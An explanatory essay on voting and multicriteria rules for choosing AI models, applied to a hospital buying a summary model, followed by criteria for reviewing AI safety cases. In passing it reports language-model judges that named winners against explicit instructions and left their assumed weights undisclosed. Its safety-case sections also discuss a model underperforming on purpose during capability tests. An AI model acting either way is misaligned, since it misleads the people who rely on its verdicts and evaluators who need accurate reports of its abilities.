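Boyer-Kassem's 2026 working paper applies Majority Judgment to theory choice, starting from eight conditions. The rule must take grades as input and accept any combination of them. The order in which the criteria or theories are listed must not affect the result. If two theories are tied and one then gets a better grade on some criterion, that theory must move ahead. The rule must also compare every pair of theories, produce no cycles, and never reverse the order of two theories because a third is added.

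Two of these conditions are open to challenge. Morreau's point that some rankings can never occur could apply to grades too. Boyer-Kassem answers that scientists need one rule they can use whatever the theories and criteria are. He is more willing to give up the requirement to compare every pair. A scientist has to decide which theory to work on, but a university can teach two rival theories and a funder can split its budget.

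Infinitely many rules meet the eight conditions, including any that attaches points to grades and adds them up. Majority Judgment also meets them, and works as follows:

1. List each theory's grades from best to worst. If a criterion has double weight, list its grade twice.
2. Compare the middle grades, or the middle two if the number of grades is even. A theory with a better middle grade wins.
3. If the middle grades are the same, compare the next grade on each side, and keep moving outwards until the theories differ. A theory wins if one of its two grades is better and the other is at least as good.
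4. If one theory has the better upper grade and the other has the better lower grade, the theory whose grades are closer together wins.

At the hospital, A and B both have a middle grade of Good. A's other grades are Very Good and Poor, while B's are Good and Fair, so B wins under step 4.

In Boyer-Kassem's astronomy example, Ptolemy's grades are Good, Good and Fair, and Copernicus's are Very Good, Good and Bad. Both have Good in the middle. Ptolemy's outer grades are one level apart and Copernicus's are three, so Ptolemy wins under step 4. If simplicity counts double, Ptolemy has Good, Good, Fair and Fair, and Copernicus has Very Good, Very Good, Good and Bad. Copernicus's middle grades are then Very Good and Good, which are higher than Ptolemy's Good and Fair, so Copernicus wins.

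Copernicus wins if simplicity gets any extra weight, however small, so doubling its weight is far more than necessary. Suppose accuracy and consistency each count 10 times and simplicity 11 times, which gives each theory 31 grades. The middle grade, the 16th, is Good for both. The theories first differ five places either side of the middle, where Copernicus has Very Good and Good while Ptolemy has Good and Fair, so Copernicus wins.

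Ptolemy's lead at equal weights also depends on the tie-break. If Bad, Fair, Good and Very Good are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, both theories total 8. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) describes alternative tie-breaks that Fabre devised for median grades. One of them adds *p* − *q* to the median, where *p* is the share of grades above it and *q* the share below. This gives Ptolemy 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 and Copernicus 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so Copernicus wins even at equal weights. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) argues for the original tie-break in elections with three grades, but accepts that others may suit juries that use more grades, as in figure skating. A panel reviewing models would have to choose its tie-break before seeing the grades.

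### Errors and polarised pairs

To narrow down the infinitely many rules, Boyer-Kassem adds a ninth condition, error-proofness. Suppose Ptolemy leads overall but simplicity favours Copernicus. Grading simplicity more extremely, by mistake or out of bias, must not then improve Copernicus's overall standing or worsen Ptolemy's. Adding up points fails this condition, because every change in a grade changes a total.

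No rule can meet all nine conditions for every pair of theories. Balinski and Laraki's proof of the equivalent result for voters shows why. If a rule were error-proof, replacing each criterion's grades with the top grade for the theory it favours and the bottom grade for the other would not change the result. The rule would then be pairwise majority, which depends only on how many criteria favour each theory and can produce cycles.

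Boyer-Kassem therefore requires error-proofness only for polarised pairs. Two theories are polarised if, whenever one criterion grades the first theory higher than another criterion does, it grades the second theory no higher than that other criterion does. On such pairs, Majority Judgment agrees with a majority vote unless one of them produces a tie, and exaggerating grades can't change a majority vote between two candidates. Boyer-Kassem concludes that Majority Judgment is the only rule that meets the eight conditions and is error-proof for polarised pairs.

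Balinski and Laraki prove this uniqueness for large electorates, where close ties around the middle grade almost never happen. The proof does not cover an electorate as small as three criteria, and here a reviewer who favoured Copernicus could gain by exaggerating, even though Ptolemy and Copernicus are a polarised pair. Lowering Ptolemy's grade for simplicity from Fair to Bad gives him Good, Good and Bad against Copernicus's Very Good, Good and Bad, so Copernicus wins. Panels with only a few criteria should not rely on the method to prevent such exaggeration.

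### Grading by person or by criterion

When several scientists grade the theories, someone also has to combine their views. Gaertner and Wüthrich suggest turning each scientist's totals into a ranking and using the Borda count, which means a third theory can again reverse the order of two others. Boyer-Kassem avoids this by using Majority Judgment twice, once across criteria and once across scientists. But the result can depend on which comes first, as in his example of three scientists who grade two theories on three equally weighted criteria:

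| Criterion | Theory A: scientists 1, 2, 3 | Median for A | Theory B: scientists 1, 2, 3 | Median for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Good, Good, Fair | Good | Good, Good, Fair | Good |
| β | Good, Fair, Fair | Fair | Good, Fair, Good | Good |
| γ | Fair, Good, Fair | Fair | Fair, Fair, Fair | Fair |
| Each scientist's median | Good, Good, Fair | | Good, Fair, Fair | |

If each scientist first reaches an overall grade, A gets a Good and B a Fair (bottom row), so A wins. If the group first agrees on a grade for each criterion, A gets a Fair and B a Good (median columns), so B wins. Pooling all nine grades for each theory produces a tie, because each has four Goods and five Fairs.

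Boyer-Kassem recommends grading by person first as the default, which lets each scientist choose, interpret and weight the criteria in their own way. Grading by criterion first requires everyone to mean the same thing by each criterion, but it lets the group explain its verdict, for example by reporting that it graded Theory A only Fair on β. He notes that funding agencies can grade this way because they usually give their reviewers explicit definitions. A regulator who has to tell a developer why a system failed would also have reason to grade by criterion first.

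### What reviewers mean by "good"

Boyer-Kassem's paper is about scientific theories, so using its method to review AI models or safety cases is an extension. One attraction is that a median grade makes sense even for a single candidate, such as a safety case with no rival. But the method works only if the reviewers understand the grades in the same way.

Small differences in how people understand the grades can change the winner. If the hospital raised the threshold for Good from 70 to 75, A would get Very Good, Fair and Poor, B would get Good, Fair and Fair, and C would get Very Good, Fair and Fair. C would move from last place to first without any change in the models.

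Morreau shows how graders with different thresholds can mislead whoever combines their grades. Two teachers each mark a test taken by two job candidates, Jack and Jill. Mr. Easy gives a B for 60%, while Ms. Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for anything up to 65%. Jack gets two Bs, and Jill gets a B from Easy and a D from Measly. Yet Jack may have scored 63% with Easy and 88% with Measly, and Jill 89% and 64%, which would put Jill two points ahead in total.

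He also proves that if nothing is known about the graders' thresholds, their grades carry no more information than rankings, and Arrow's problem returns. A grading rule can still meet versions of Arrow's conditions, but its results may contradict what the graders think of the candidates.

Reviewers can reduce this risk by grading the same practice cases, discussing their differences and writing down what each grade requires. Morreau points out that expert panels do this routinely, whereas a country can't train its voters to agree on what "Good" means. Differences in how people use the grades might cancel out among many thousands of voters, but a panel of three can't rely on that.

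Training reviewers to agree with one another doesn't ensure that a Good for accuracy is worth the same as a Good for simplicity. If the auditor thinks 70 is an acceptable score for accuracy but a weak score for simplicity, she will want different thresholds for the two. Setting thresholds therefore involves some of the same judgements as setting weights, and stakeholders who disagree about weights will probably disagree about thresholds too.

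### Ignoring where a grade came from

With equal weights, Majority Judgment ignores which criterion received which grade, as the conditions require. Suppose one model gets Very Good for accuracy and Poor for simplicity, and another gets the reverse but is otherwise the same. Swapping the two criteria's labels turns each model into the other, so a rule that ignores labels must rank them equally. This is desirable in a jury, because judges are entitled to an equal say, but criteria need not count equally. A hospital might well consider poor accuracy much worse than poor simplicity.

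Giving accuracy more weight helps, but a median can still hide very low grades. With five equally weighted criteria, a model with three Excellents and two Poors has a majority grade of Excellent and beats a model that is Very Good on all five. If one of those Poors is for dangerous errors, few reviewers would accept this result. They could prevent it by setting minimum requirements before combining the grades. Boyer-Kassem allows a veto when certain patterns of grades appear among the top theories, but only so that those theories can share teaching time or funding.

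### Objections from voting theory

Majority Judgment can disagree with a majority even when there are only two candidates, which is the main objection in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017). Suppose Model X gets Good, Fair and Poor on three criteria, and Model Y gets Fair, Poor and Very Good. X is one step better on two criteria, so it wins a majority vote. Majority Judgment picks Y, because Y's grades from best to worst are Very Good, Fair and Poor, while X's are Good, Fair and Poor. Balinski and Laraki argue that the majority vote is wrong here, because it elects a candidate with a plainly worse set of grades.

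Their reply is convincing when the voters are criteria, since one large lead can fairly outweigh two small ones, but it is less convincing when the voters are people. In 2015, six jurors at Université Paris-Dauphine used Majority Judgment to grade applicants for doctoral fellowships. Three jurors graded one applicant above another and two did the reverse, but the applicant with less support ranked higher because that applicant's grades were closer together. The three jurors could reasonably ask why consistent grades should count for more than their preference.

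Another objection is the no-show paradox, in which a voter's support for a candidate makes that candidate lose. Adding a criterion can have the same effect. For example, if Model X has three Goods and Model Y has Excellent, Good and Poor, X wins because its grades are closer together. If the reviewers then add a criterion on which X is Excellent and Y only Very Good, X's middle two grades are Good and Good, while Y's are Very Good and Good. Y now wins, even though X did better on the new criterion.

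In *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* (2020), Balinski and Laraki accept that the paradox can occur in theory but consider it practically impossible. That may be true of elections, but we can't assume it's true of a review with three or four criteria. They also prove that the paradox can't occur with only three grades. A panel could therefore use just Good, Fair and Poor, but it would then have to give a barely acceptable model and a nearly good one the same grade.

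## Deciding when the weights stay in dispute

After the models are graded, the doctor, the records manager and the auditor may still disagree about how much each criterion should count, but the hospital has to buy one model to summarise its records. Of the three original models, A scores 90 for accuracy, 50 for consistency and 40 for simplicity, B scores 70, 80 and 60, and C scores 60, 60 and 95. The doctor's weights favour A, the records manager's favour B and the auditor's favour C. If all three people keep their weights, the hospital may be able to rule out some models, but it can't choose one without a rule for handling the disagreement.

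### Dominance and the Pareto set

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the scores and gives every criterion some weight must prefer the dominant candidate. The Pareto set consists of the candidates that no other dominates. A, B and C all belong to it, since each has the best score on one criterion.

A model can belong to the Pareto set and still lose under weighted addition, whatever the weights. Suppose Model E scores 68, 60 and 62. Nothing dominates it, because it is more consistent than A, simpler than B and more accurate than C. But it loses to C if simplicity has at least half the weight, and to B otherwise.

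Dominance can settle many comparisons. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four criteria and also named an overall winner. One model dominated the other in 78% of them. Finer scores would probably lower this figure, because people could only call each criterion a win, a loss or a tie, and a tie never prevents dominance.

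Dominance also depends on whose scores are used. In a second dataset, four people judged each pair of answers. When Pan and colleagues applied dominance to a person's own scores, the result contradicted that person's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other three people's scores instead, the result contradicted the verdict in 28.8%. The hospital's stakeholders agree on the scores, so they can rely on dominance more safely than people who disagree about them.

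### Agreeing on part of the weights

Stakeholders who can't agree on exact weights may agree on something weaker, such as "accuracy matters most". Let *W* be the set of weights that fit whatever they have agreed. Candidate *a* beats candidate *b* for certain if its lead

Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* (*v<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) − *v<sub>i</sub>*(*b*))

is positive for every *w* in *W*. When the agreed conditions are linear, an analyst only has to check the corners of *W*.

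Suppose the hospital's management decides that accuracy counts at least as much as consistency, and consistency at least as much as simplicity. The corners of the allowed weights are all the weight on accuracy, an even split between accuracy and consistency, and an even split among all three. B leads C by 10 and 15 points at the first two corners but trails by 1.7 at the last, so C can't be ruled out. If management also limits simplicity to a quarter of the weight, B always leads C by at least 1.25 points, which rules out C but leaves the choice between A and B open. The auditor would object to both conditions because she puts simplicity first.

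Extra conditions like these are riskier than dominance. In HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues required each of the four weights to lie between 0.2 and 0.4, which settled another 2.5% of comparisons. The results contradicted people's overall verdicts in 3.9% of these new cases, compared with 0.9% of the cases settled by dominance. In the other dataset, they inferred limits on each person's weights from up to four of that person's earlier choices, and 16 of the 106 new results they could check were wrong. Dominance leaves open the comparisons in which the criteria conflict, so a mistaken assumption about weights causes more errors there.

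Language models used as judges sometimes supply missing weights without disclosing them. Pan and colleagues gave six openly available models exact results on five pass-or-fail criteria and told them to withhold a verdict if each answer was ahead on at least one criterion. The models made no mistakes where one answer dominated, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicting pairs. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the order was swapped, that answer was ahead on more criteria, a choice the instructions expressly forbade. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't determine which trade-off to use when the instructions don't specify one. When the researchers omitted the rule, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 44% of 400 judgements on conflicting pairs, and it left its assumptions unstated in two-thirds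 of those. A hospital that asks a language model to compare suppliers could get a verdict based on weights that nobody at the hospital chose.

Some conclusions hold across a wide range of weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which ranks language models on how they change register with the prompt, found the same four models at the top under every way of combining its measures, though the order of the top three depended on the weights. In *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), a coding benchmark, the top two places stayed the same under the alternative weights, but lower places changed. This test was less demanding than the first because all its weightings kept the criteria in the same order of importance.

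### Counting all the possible weights

Another approach measures what share of the possible weights favours each candidate. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) estimates this by simulation. The analyst draws a set of weights at random, ranks the candidates, and repeats this many times (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026, *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*). The share of draws in which a candidate takes a given place is its rank acceptability index for that place.

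With three criteria and fixed scores, one can calculate the shares exactly. If all weights are equally likely, the hospital's models do as follows:

| Model | First | Second | Last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 12% | 71% | 2.54 |
| B | 36% | 59% | 5% | 1.69 |
| C | 47% | 29% | 24% | 1.77 |

C comes first most often, but B has the better average rank because it almost never comes last. B also ranks above C under 50.5% of the weights. Pelegrina and Pelissari describe two standard ways to turn such a table into a single ranking, and they give different winners here. Ordering the models by average rank puts B first, while choosing the ranking whose places have the highest total share puts C first.

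SMAA also reports each candidate's central weights, the average of all the weights under which it wins. These are about 0.72 on accuracy for A, 0.57 on consistency for B, and 0.54 on simplicity for C, close to what the doctor, the records manager and the auditor said they wanted. The central weights are probably the most useful part of the analysis for people in a dispute, because they describe the kind of person who would choose each model.

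A wins under 17% of the weights, but that doesn't mean that 17% of doctors or patients would choose it. Treating all weights as equally likely isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how the criteria are scaled. If the analyst first applies min-max normalisation and then treats all weights on the new scales as equally likely, B wins under 47% of them and C under 30%, even though the models haven't changed. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) therefore treats the distribution of weights as preference information. Partial agreement among stakeholders can narrow that distribution. If they agree that accuracy has the largest weight, A's share of wins rises to 52%, with B and C at 24% each.

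Analysts can also change how much each simulated ranking counts. Pelegrina and Pelissari give more influence to rankings in which a disadvantaged group is proportionately represented in the top places. That may be a good idea when the candidates are people, but the resulting shares reflect group representation as well as the weights.

### The worst case, the largest regret and a vote

The hospital could instead use only the three sets of weights that its stakeholders hold. One rule is to choose the model whose lowest total is highest. A's lowest total is 52, B's is 66 and C's is 63.5, so B wins. Under this rule, nobody ends up with a model they consider very bad. Planning for the worst case often changes the decision. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026), language models posing as stakeholders weighed waiting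 times, workload and cost. In most cases, allowing for uncertainty about those weights led to different clinic schedules or emergency department set-ups from the ones that average weights favoured.

The worst-case rule gives a lot of power to a stakeholder who rates everything poorly. If a fourth person gave all three models between 50 and 52 points, that person's totals would determine the choice, even though they hardly care which model the hospital buys.

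Minimax regret avoids this by measuring what each stakeholder loses compared with their own favourite. If *V<sub>k</sub>*(*a*) is stakeholder *k*'s total for candidate *a*, the rule chooses the candidate with the smallest value of

max<sub>*k*</sub> [max<sub>*b*</sub> *V<sub>k</sub>*(*b*) − *V<sub>k</sub>*(*a*)]

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's regret | 0 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Records manager's regret | 13 | 0 | 6 |
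| Auditor's regret | 29 | 15 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 29 | 15 | **13.5** |

C wins by 1.5 points. Climate researchers use the same calculation when they are uncertain about facts. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares 100 policies across 100 versions of how the world might work and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It also tries picking the policy with the smallest average regret. At the hospital, choosing the smallest average regret gives the same answer as averaging the totals, which is C again.

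The minimax regret choice can change when the set of available models changes. Suppose a supplier adds Model F, with 100 for accuracy, 40 for consistency and 20 for simplicity. The doctor gives it 80 points, 3 more than A, so her regret rises to 9 for B and 16.5 for C. C's largest regret is now above B's 15, so under this rule the hospital should switch from C to B, even though it isn't going to buy F. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the related point that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another. A hospital that uses this rule has to repeat the calculation each time a supplier updates a model.

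The rule also ignores how many people are unhappy. If the hospital invited a hundred patients who weight accuracy 0.5, consistency 0.4 and simplicity 0.1, each would prefer B to C by 9.5 points. Minimax regret would still choose C, because none of their regrets exceeds the doctor's 13.5.

Some regrets could count for less than others. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) multiplies the regret in each state of the world by the degree to which that state counts as possible. Applied to stakeholders, the multiplier would reflect the strength of each one's claim. If the auditor's regret counted for less than 90% of the others', B would win. People would then argue about the multipliers instead of the weights. There are only three multipliers, but a small change in them decides the outcome.

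A majority vote doesn't require comparing one person's points with another's. Each stakeholder has a different first choice, so the hospital has to hold votes between pairs of models. The doctor and the records manager prefer B to C, and the records manager and the auditor prefer B to A, so B wins. The result doesn't reflect how strongly the auditor prefers C. Voting can also fail to produce a winner, as it does with the simplified version of A, where the three stakeholders' votes form the same cycle as the three criteria did.

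### Minimum requirements

Most of these rules start from weighted totals, so they don't help people who reject adding scores across criteria. Bergup and colleagues found such people in their energy study, where stakeholders largely rejected what the additive model implied. Someone may hold that no gain in simplicity justifies a model that gets too many summaries wrong. A minimum requirement expresses this view, and a minimum accuracy of 65 would remove C before any weighing. The worst-case rule, minimax regret and the vote would then all choose B over A.

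Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes this order for AI systems generally. Assessors first look for serious infringement of basic rights, legal prohibitions, clearly discriminatory uses, or the lack of an independent way to correct mistakes. If they find any of these, they withhold approval however good the other scores are. They then compare the remaining systems on criteria such as performance, errors by group, accessibility and cost, and may use a weighted sum. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

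The argument about rights is that averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a new model is 2 points more accurate for 95% of patients and 20 points less accurate for the 5% whose notes are in another language. Average accuracy rises by 0.9 points, so anyone who scores only the average will approve the model. Giving accuracy a higher weight makes the problem worse. Requiring a minimum accuracy for each group of patients prevents it and protects people who aren't present to bargain over the weights.

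For catastrophic risks, a weighted sum depends on numbers nobody knows. If a disaster counts as a loss of 10 million points and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the expected loss is 10 points. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 100 points, enough to cancel a perfect score. A limit on the probability would need the same unreliable estimate, and regulators would have to decide separately how sure they must be that a risk is low enough. But a minimum requirement can apply to something easier to check. In one of Ahn's examples, an AI agent must not transfer money to an outside account without explicit authorisation.

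Decision analysts have long defended the opposite position, that people should face trade-offs openly. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, holds that good decisions with several objectives require trade-offs that properly express the decision-maker's values. In a paper on how communities manage environmental risks, Gregory blames many failed policies partly on reluctance to address difficult trade-offs. Ease of use is another argument for weighted sums. Joonbakhsh and colleagues chose one for HugSelect because users can see what each criterion contributes and adjust their priorities.

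On this view, a fixed minimum is itself an odd trade-off. If the minimum accuracy is 65, no amount of simplicity can make up for a drop from 65 to 64, but a drop from 66 to 65 counts only at its ordinary weight. The help pages of Comparion, a decision-making program, warn that a cost limit of $100 could eliminate a far better option at $101. They recommend screening options for conditions such as technical feasibility and weighing cost against the other criteria.

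Measurement error makes trivial shortfalls more troubling. If the accuracy score comes from a test of 1,000 questions, a model that would be right 66% of the time in the long run will miss a 65% minimum about once in four attempts. The hospital could retest borderline models on more questions, or replace the cutoff with a penalty that grows steeply as accuracy falls. Pan and colleagues tried another compromise in HUMAINE, where they capped the weight on safety at 55% and the weight on each other criterion at 40%. Under those caps, a model that was better on the three other criteria but worse on safety was neither automatically preferred nor rejected, and a person could review such cases.

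The case for full trade-offs seems stronger for the accuracy of record summaries than for rights, because a summary model with an accuracy of 64 doesn't differ in kind from one with 65. For rights, a fixed limit that occasionally blocks a slightly better system may be reasonable, because it avoids reopening the question whenever someone has a commercial reason to cross it. Whoever sets the limit still has to consider what it will exclude, which means weighing one thing against another at least once.

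Two mistakes are common to both kinds of case. One is to treat missing evidence as a pass. Ahn insists that "undetermined" is different from "no issues", so a supplier who has never tested its model on children's records hasn't met a requirement about them. The other is to forget a criterion once every remaining candidate has passed it. A and B both meet the minimum accuracy of 65, but A's 20-point lead should still count when they are compared.

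### Who sets the lines and picks the rule

Minimum requirements can shift the dispute from the weights to the minimums. At the hospital, each stakeholder could get her favourite by setting just one minimum. A minimum accuracy of 75 leaves only A, a minimum consistency of 65 leaves only B, and a minimum simplicity of 65 leaves only C. None of these sounds unreasonable on its own, but together they rule out every option.

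The same is true of the rules for handling disagreement. The worst-case rule and the vote favour B, so the records manager has a reason to recommend them, and the auditor has a reason to recommend minimax regret. Both can also defend their choice on principle. The worst-case rule protects whoever would be worst served, minimax regret limits the strongest complaint anyone could have, and a vote gives each person an equal say. Choosing among these aims is a value judgement, like choosing weights, and the hospital cannot settle it by calculation.

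The hospital can choose the decision rule before anyone knows how the models score. The auditor would then have to ask which rule she'd accept if she might be outvoted. But people sometimes discover what they care about only when they see real options, and a cutoff set before the scores are known may exclude every candidate. The hospital could therefore let stakeholders revise a cutoff later if they give a reason that doesn't depend on which model the change helps.

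Who makes the choice also matters. The staff who will use a model have the best claim to decide matters of convenience, such as how much training it requires, but not matters of patients' rights. Ahn argues that a survey or a weighted vote can't justify taking basic rights from a minority, and wants independent review and limits on the discretion of whoever owns the policy. Legislators or regulators can set such requirements for all hospitals at once, which also stops a supplier from shopping around for the most lenient buyer. None of the hospital's three stakeholders is a patient, so patients might still reject a rule that satisfies all three.

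## Criteria for reviewing a safety case

Once the hospital has chosen a model to summarise patient records, the supplier has to make a safety case, which is an argument that the model is safe enough to use. Someone at the hospital or a regulator then has to judge that argument. Scores, rankings and grades compare candidates on separate criteria, but the parts of a safety case depend on one another, so safety engineers review it by different criteria.

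### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from smaller claims to a larger one. A case also needs a context, which specifies the system's version, users and conditions of use.

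One common kind of case for AI models is the inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. Here is a short hypothetical one:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Model M cannot enable an untrained person to break into a company's computer network |
| Context | The March version of M, used through the supplier's chat service |
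| Argument step | A break-in uses known methods or new ones, so it is enough to rule out both |
| Sub-claim on known methods | M gives untrained people no useful help with known methods |
| Evidence | On practice networks, 30 volunteers with M did no better than 30 with only a search engine |
| Sub-claim on new methods | M cannot devise new methods |
| Evidence | M failed all 40 tasks that involve finding an unknown weakness in software |

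The conclusion depends on at least seven premises:

1. Known and new methods cover every way of breaking in.
2. The researchers recorded the volunteers' results correctly.
3. The practice networks are enough like real ones.
4. The researchers marked the 40 tasks correctly.
5. A model that could devise a real attack would have passed some of the tasks.
6. The testers got the best out of M, and M was not underperforming on purpose.
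7. Customers use the version and settings that the researchers tested.

A supplier could easily present the table and leave most of these premises unstated. The last one can also become false after the review. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change in ways the application's owner can't control.

Safety engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used notation, rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain argument steps, circles contain evidence, and other symbols link the argument to its context. Graydon analysed how engineers use GSN's context symbol and found that its definitions allow several interpretations, so readers may place more confidence in a system than the argument justifies. For example, "used through the supplier's chat service" could limit the claim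 about M to that service, or it could be an assumption that nobody will access M any other way. On the second reading, a leak of the model would undermine the case.

### Four criteria from the GSN standard

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, or SCSC, maintains the notation. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) is meant for people who evaluate arguments as well as those who write them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, summarise its four review criteria:

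- Argument comprehension: the reviewer can find the claims, evidence and context, and can trace how they connect.
- Well-formedness: the argument has no structural errors, such as circular reasoning, a claim without support, or evidence with no clear role.
- Expressive sufficiency: the argument is complete and unambiguous, and its documentation explains the context.
- Argument criticism and defeat: the premises, taken together, are convincing enough to support the conclusion.

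Reviewers apply the criteria in this order because they have to understand an argument before they can criticise it. Each criterion also takes more effort and expertise than the one before. A careful reader can see that both sub-claims about M have some evidence, but it takes knowledge of computer security to judge whether "known" and "new" cover an attack that combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. For this last criterion, the standard lists six attributes: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness.

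Many reviewers struggle with the first criterion. One safety case for an air traffic control system ran to more than 500 pages and referred to nearly 400 other documents. Safety engineers call the work of finding the argument in such material "industrial archaeology". Yu and colleagues warn that this work can lead reviewers to comment mainly on how the case is presented rather than on whether it is right.

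### Validity, evidence and doubts in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that concentrates on whether the argument succeeds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an inability argument about cyberattacks. Developers first build a positive case for the claim, then they and their critics search for reasons it might be wrong, and finally someone decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The aim is a justification so thorough that no credible doubt could still change the decision.

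The positive case has to be logically valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical claim that a company can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims set time limits for monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. Even if the limits add up to seven days, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the company might lose a week between activities. The argument is valid only if it adds the premise that each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Reviewers can then ask whether that premise is realistic.

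Validity doesn't show that the premises are true, so reviewers also weigh the evidence. A reviewer may be confident in a claim *C* after seeing evidence *E* only because she was confident beforehand. Two of the measures in Assurance 2.0 therefore compare her confidence before and after:

Eells: P(*C* | *E*) − P(*C*)

Keynes: log [P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*)]

If the trial with volunteers raises her confidence that M gives no useful help from 90% to 92%, it scores 0.02 on the Eells measure. If it raises her confidence from 50% to 80%, it scores 0.30, even though she ends up less confident than in the first case.

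A second piece of evidence adds most when it is surprising given the first, but not surprising if the claim is also true:

P(*C* | *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>) / P(*C* | *E*<sub>1</sub>) = P(*E*<sub>2</sub> | *C*, *E*<sub>1</sub>) / P(*E*<sub>2</sub> | *E*<sub>1</sub>)

Suppose the reviewer is 75% confident in the claim after the first trial. If the supplier repeats the trial with similar volunteers, she thinks the same result is 98% likely overall and 99% likely if the claim is true. That result would raise her confidence only to about 76%. A contest in which professional hackers coach the volunteers is a harder test. If she thinks a good result is 80% likely overall and 98% likely if the claim is true, that result would raise her confidence to about 92%.

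In the second stage, reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine part of the case if they held. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

| Type | What it challenges | Example for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | An untrained customer has broken into a company's network with M's help |
| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | Ten of the volunteers using M misunderstood their instructions |
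| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | M failed the 40 tasks because the testers' prompts were poor |

Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because the test results can still be accurate. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

Some doubts will remain. For example, a supplier may be unable to prove that M wasn't underperforming on purpose. In the third stage, developers record each doubt and assess whether its risk is small enough to accept. A reviewer should be able to see who accepted each risk and why. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the harm at stake.

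### Accuracy, consistency and simplicity in an argument

Kuhn's criteria have rough counterparts in safety case reviews. Accuracy corresponds to the weight of the evidence, including whether success or failure on a test is good evidence of how the model will perform in real use. Consistency corresponds partly to logical validity and well-formedness. It also requires a term like "untrained person" to mean the same thing in the top-level claim as in the trial. Simplicity corresponds to how easy the case is to understand and how few premises it has that could fail.

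The search for defeaters has no obvious counterpart in Kuhn's list. Scientists who defend a rival theory have reasons to look for faults in the established one. A safety case seldom has a rival, so someone has to be assigned to look for its faults.

Stakeholders can disagree about a safety case even if nobody assigns weights to its parts. They may set different standards for "useful help", trust a premise to different degrees, or accept different amounts of remaining doubt.

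### Why strong steps can't make up for weak ones

Weighted addition is a compensatory rule, which means high scores on some premises can offset a low score on another. It fits M's safety case badly because the conclusion needs every premise. Suppose a reviewer scores each of the case's seven premises out of 100 and takes the average. Six premises get 100, but the premise that testers got the best out of M gets 0, so the average is 86. If M was underperforming on purpose, its failures show very little about what it can do, however carefully the researchers recorded them. A second case that scores 80 on every premise is clearly the better argument, but it gets a lower average.

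A minimum requirement for each premise would catch this fault, but it wouldn't account for small doubts that add up across premises. With 95% confidence in each of seven independent premises, a reviewer can be only about 70% confident in all of them. The geometric mean correctly gives zero to an argument with one premise at zero, but it also ignores this accumulated doubt, giving 95% to an argument with seven premises at 95%.

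Barrett and colleagues worked backwards from the overall confidence they wanted. Their fragment of a cyberattack case had seven components, all of which had to hold. They used two methods from Assurance 2.0 to find the confidence *p* that each component needs for 95% overall. The product method multiplies the confidences:

*p*<sup>7</sup> = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 0.9927

The sum of doubts adds up the chances that each component is wrong:

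7(1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

Both come to about 99.3%, which allows roughly one mistake in 140 such judgements. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future. A whole safety case is harder still, because with 70 components, each would need about 99.93%.

The product method assumes that the components are independent, but the sum of doubts needs no such assumption, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Subtracting that sum from 100% gives a lower limit on overall confidence, and the true figure can be higher if the doubts overlap. If the only possible failure were a single fault that brought down all seven components, 95% confidence in each would be enough for 95% overall.

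Independent supporting arguments would lower the requirement much more. Suppose a supplier has two arguments for the same claim, each with seven components and each sufficient on its own. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the confidence in each argument. For 95% confidence overall, *q* only needs to be about 78%, so each component needs about 96.4% confidence instead of 99.3%.

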